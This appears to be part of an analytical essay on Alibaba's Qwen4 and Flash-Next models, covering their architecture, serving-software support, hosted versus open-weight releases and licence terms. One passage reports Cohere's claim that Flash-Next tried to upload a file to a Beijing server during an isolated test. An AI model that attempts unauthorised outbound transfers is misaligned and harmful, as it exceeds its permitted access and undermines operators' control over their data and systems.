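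Nobody outside Alibaba can inspect Qwen4-Max in the same way. The headline of Deutscher (2026), *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, mentions changes to attention. *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes the mixture of linear and sparse attention as a feature of the whole Qwen4 series. The flagship therefore probably uses much of the same design, but its exact layers are unknown.

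The new model is a serious alternative to Flash-Next. It scores higher on six of the 12 benchmarks that Qwen published and lower on the other six, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen4-35B-A3B 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers. On the coding test DeepSWE, it scores 61.8 against 58.7. On FrontierCode-AA, another coding test, it trails by 16.1 to 27.1. The older and larger model also stays ahead on Artificial Analysis' overall index, by 28.5 to 24.7. (Both numbers are lower than the 40 that Flash-Next scored on version 4.3 of the index, so they probably come from a newer version.)

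Alibaba's release of Qwen4-35B-A3B differs from the August release in three respects. The download has the million-token window natively, so context length is no longer a reason to choose the hosted version. The licence is Apache 2.0, so anyone can sell access to the model. Reports give the API price under the download's own name, whereas Alibaba sold the hosted versions of the two previous models of this size as "Flash".

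### Preparing software and chips for Qwen4

A new architecture is of little use to outsiders until serving programs can run it, and Flash-Next needed a lot of new code. According to LMSYS, engineers from SGLang, Qwen, NVIDIA and AMD worked together to support it on release day. They had to write a cache for the attention layers' search index, a way to fetch n-gram rows from ordinary memory, and new GPU routines for the four residual streams. In one test, the routine that reads from the streams made text generation 7.6% faster on its own.

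The earlier preview, Qwen3-Next, shows how such work can make later models easier to run. vLLM (2025) announced support the day Qwen3-Next came out in September 2025, but users had to install a nightly build, an unfinished version updated daily. vLLM also had to manage two kinds of memory at once, one for the Gated DeltaNet layers and one for normal attention. Eleven months later, the Qwen3.8-Max weights ran on vLLM "out of the box" (vLLM, 2026) because they used the Qwen3.5 architecture.

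The preparation for Qwen4 only partly succeeded. On 4 December, 智东西 listed eight programs that already supported Qwen4-35B-A3B, including llama.cpp and Ollama, which are popular with home users. Kellogg describes vLLM fetching table rows from ordinary memory while the GPU computes layer 1. SGLang had used the same technique for Flash-Next in August, so developers could build on a known method.

But two days after the release, vLLM's support was still only in its development code and a special software image, according to PyTorchKR. SGLang's was in a special image and in code its developers had not yet merged into the main program. Qwen also uses a new label for the architecture on Hugging Face, "qwen4_moe", whereas Flash-Next's is "qwen4_exp". Software that could run the preview might therefore need changes to run Qwen4.

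A more basic objection is that Qwen didn't need a public release to prepare its main partners. SGLang had support ready on the first day, so its developers must have had access to the design beforehand. LMSYS names three Qwen engineers among the contributors. Alibaba could have kept working with SGLang, NVIDIA and AMD in private until Qwen4 was ready.

A public release reaches people who don't get early access, such as researchers, developers of smaller programs, and volunteers who make compressed copies of the model. They can find faults on hardware that Qwen's partners never test. This is a good reason to publish a preview, but it doesn't explain the hosted version or the licence.

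Chinese chips may have been another reason for the split. Qwen says the n-gram table makes the model easier to run on accelerators with little memory. TNW reads this as a response to American export controls, which keep Chinese companies from buying the best chips. In December, Alibaba's platform began offering Qwen4-35B-A3B on Zhenwu chips from T-Head, Alibaba's own chip company, as 东方财富网's *阿里开源Qwen4中等尺寸模型* (2026) reported. But Alibaba could have adapted its own chips privately, and LMSYS's account of the August work mentions no Chinese chip maker. The chip shortage therefore better explains why Qwen chose the design than why it published the design early.

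This explanation depends on Qwen4 using the same architecture as the preview, because otherwise the August work would have been wasted. The first open Qwen4 model does use it. If Qwen4-Max turned out to have quite different layers, the preview would have been a guide to the smaller models only.

### An official version of an experimental model

Qwen calls Flash-Next an "experimental preview", and some businesses won't want to depend on anything with that label. A separate hosted model gives them a product that Alibaba calls official and maintains. Alibaba can also fix faults on its own servers, whereas people who downloaded a faulty file have to learn of the problem and replace it themselves.

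Stan reported that Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, said Flash-Next tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an October test in an isolated environment. A company that runs the downloaded model needs its own safeguards to block such attempts. Cohere competes with Alibaba for business customers, so an independent repeat of the test would be valuable.

The hosted version may not be any safer in this respect. If Alibaba uses the same weights, the hosted model has the same tendencies, even if it is called "official". To make it safer, Alibaba would have to train it further or limit what it can do on Alibaba's servers. A customer who connects the hosted model to their own tools would still need safeguards around those tools.

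Alibaba's earlier releases are a bigger problem for this explanation. The company sold hosted versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and neither open-weight version was experimental. Businesses want a managed service for ordinary models too, so the experimental label can't be the main reason the hosted Flash model exists. Alibaba also didn't treat the new architecture as unfit for customers, since it planned to put the model in QwenWork, its paid office assistant, on the night of the release.

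Alibaba's naming doesn't follow a clear rule, though the label might still explain the names. Alibaba apparently saw no need for a separate hosted name for Qwen4-35B-A3B, a finished model, but it used separate names for the finished Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models.

Comparing the two Flash models' outputs token by token could provide better evidence. If the weights were identical, the only difference between "experimental" and "official" would be the service around the model. Signs of extra post-training in the hosted version would suggest that Alibaba finished an experimental model before selling it.

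### Free weights and paying customers

Free weights can also work as advertising. A developer tries the model on a private machine, builds a program around it, and needs more capacity once the program has many users. Switching to Alibaba's API then takes only a few code changes, and for most developers the API costs less than renting GPUs.

Qwen promotes its own services on its GitHub page for Qwen3.8, where links to its chatbot, Qoder, QwenWork and the API come before the instructions for running a model locally. It also promises "extra features, such as deep research" on its official sites. The model cards describe the hosted version too, so people who come to download the weights also read about it.

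However, many people who use the weights will never become customers. TNW notes that the information company Thomson Reuters built its own model on Qwen. A company that wants to do this with Flash has to download the weights, because Alibaba doesn't offer fine-tuning for the hosted version. Once it has trained its own model, it has little reason to pay for Alibaba's standard one.

Other hosting companies can also take customers from Alibaba. DeepInfra, for example, offers Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on its own servers, as the model's Apache 2.0 license allows. Its page for the model includes Qwen's recommendation of Alibaba's service, but customers who choose DeepInfra pay DeepInfra, and Alibaba earns nothing from their use of a model it spent a great deal to train.

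The most direct evidence would be the share of API customers who used the open weights first, but Alibaba doesn't appear to publish that figure. Its cloud revenue is a poor substitute because it could also grow from new customers who went straight to the API or rented servers for something else.

Qwen4-Max offers an indirect test of the advertising explanation. If it attracts as many customers as Qwen3.8-Max did, a free copy of the same model probably isn't necessary to sell a flagship. But the smaller free models might still bring people to Qwen, so that result wouldn't rule out the explanation. It is plausible and fits every pair in the table, but it is hard to disprove.

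### Keeping rivals from reselling the model

The Flash-Next licence seems aimed at companies like DeepInfra. Businesses that offer model APIs or AI work assistants need a separate licence, and Alibaba runs both kinds of business itself. Qwen probably chose these restrictions to protect Alibaba's businesses, or at least to be paid when others compete with them.

The August licence also makes the advertising explanation more convincing. Under an Apache licence, any host can meet the demand that free weights create. The August licence still lets most companies try the model and build products on it, but a host needs Qwen's permission to serve those companies.

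The licence for Qwen3.8-Max doesn't fit this theory well, because its revenue threshold exempts small companies. If Alibaba were guarding its income, it would probably have put the stricter terms on Max, the more valuable model. Hosting costs may explain the difference. Even at 4 bits per weight, Max takes up about 1.2 terabytes, so few small companies can afford to serve it. A 4-bit copy of Flash-Next fits on a single recent GPU, so a revenue threshold in its licence would have let in many more competitors. Alibaba hasn't confirmed this reasoning, and different people could simply have written the two licences.

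FlexAI and Featherless sell access to Flash-Next, but the terms of any separate licences aren't public. If Qwen gives free licences to anyone who asks, the clause does little to protect Alibaba's sales. If it asks for a share of revenue, the clause may be meant to earn money from rivals rather than keep them out.

The Apache licence for Qwen4-35B-A3B is evidence that Alibaba doesn't have a general policy of restricting hosts. It also makes the August licence less useful to Alibaba, because a rival that can't get permission to sell Flash-Next can now sell Qwen4-35B-A3B, a newer model that beats Flash-Next on half of Qwen's published tests.

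But Alibaba may be treating models differently according to size. Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen4-35B-A3B are both small and under Apache 2.0. Flash-Next and Qwen3.8-Max are larger and have restrictions, and Qwen4-Max isn't available to download. If Alibaba published a Qwen4 model about as large as Flash-Next under Apache 2.0, the August licence would look like an abandoned experiment. Similar restrictions on such a model would suggest that Alibaba wants to keep the business of serving its larger models for itself.
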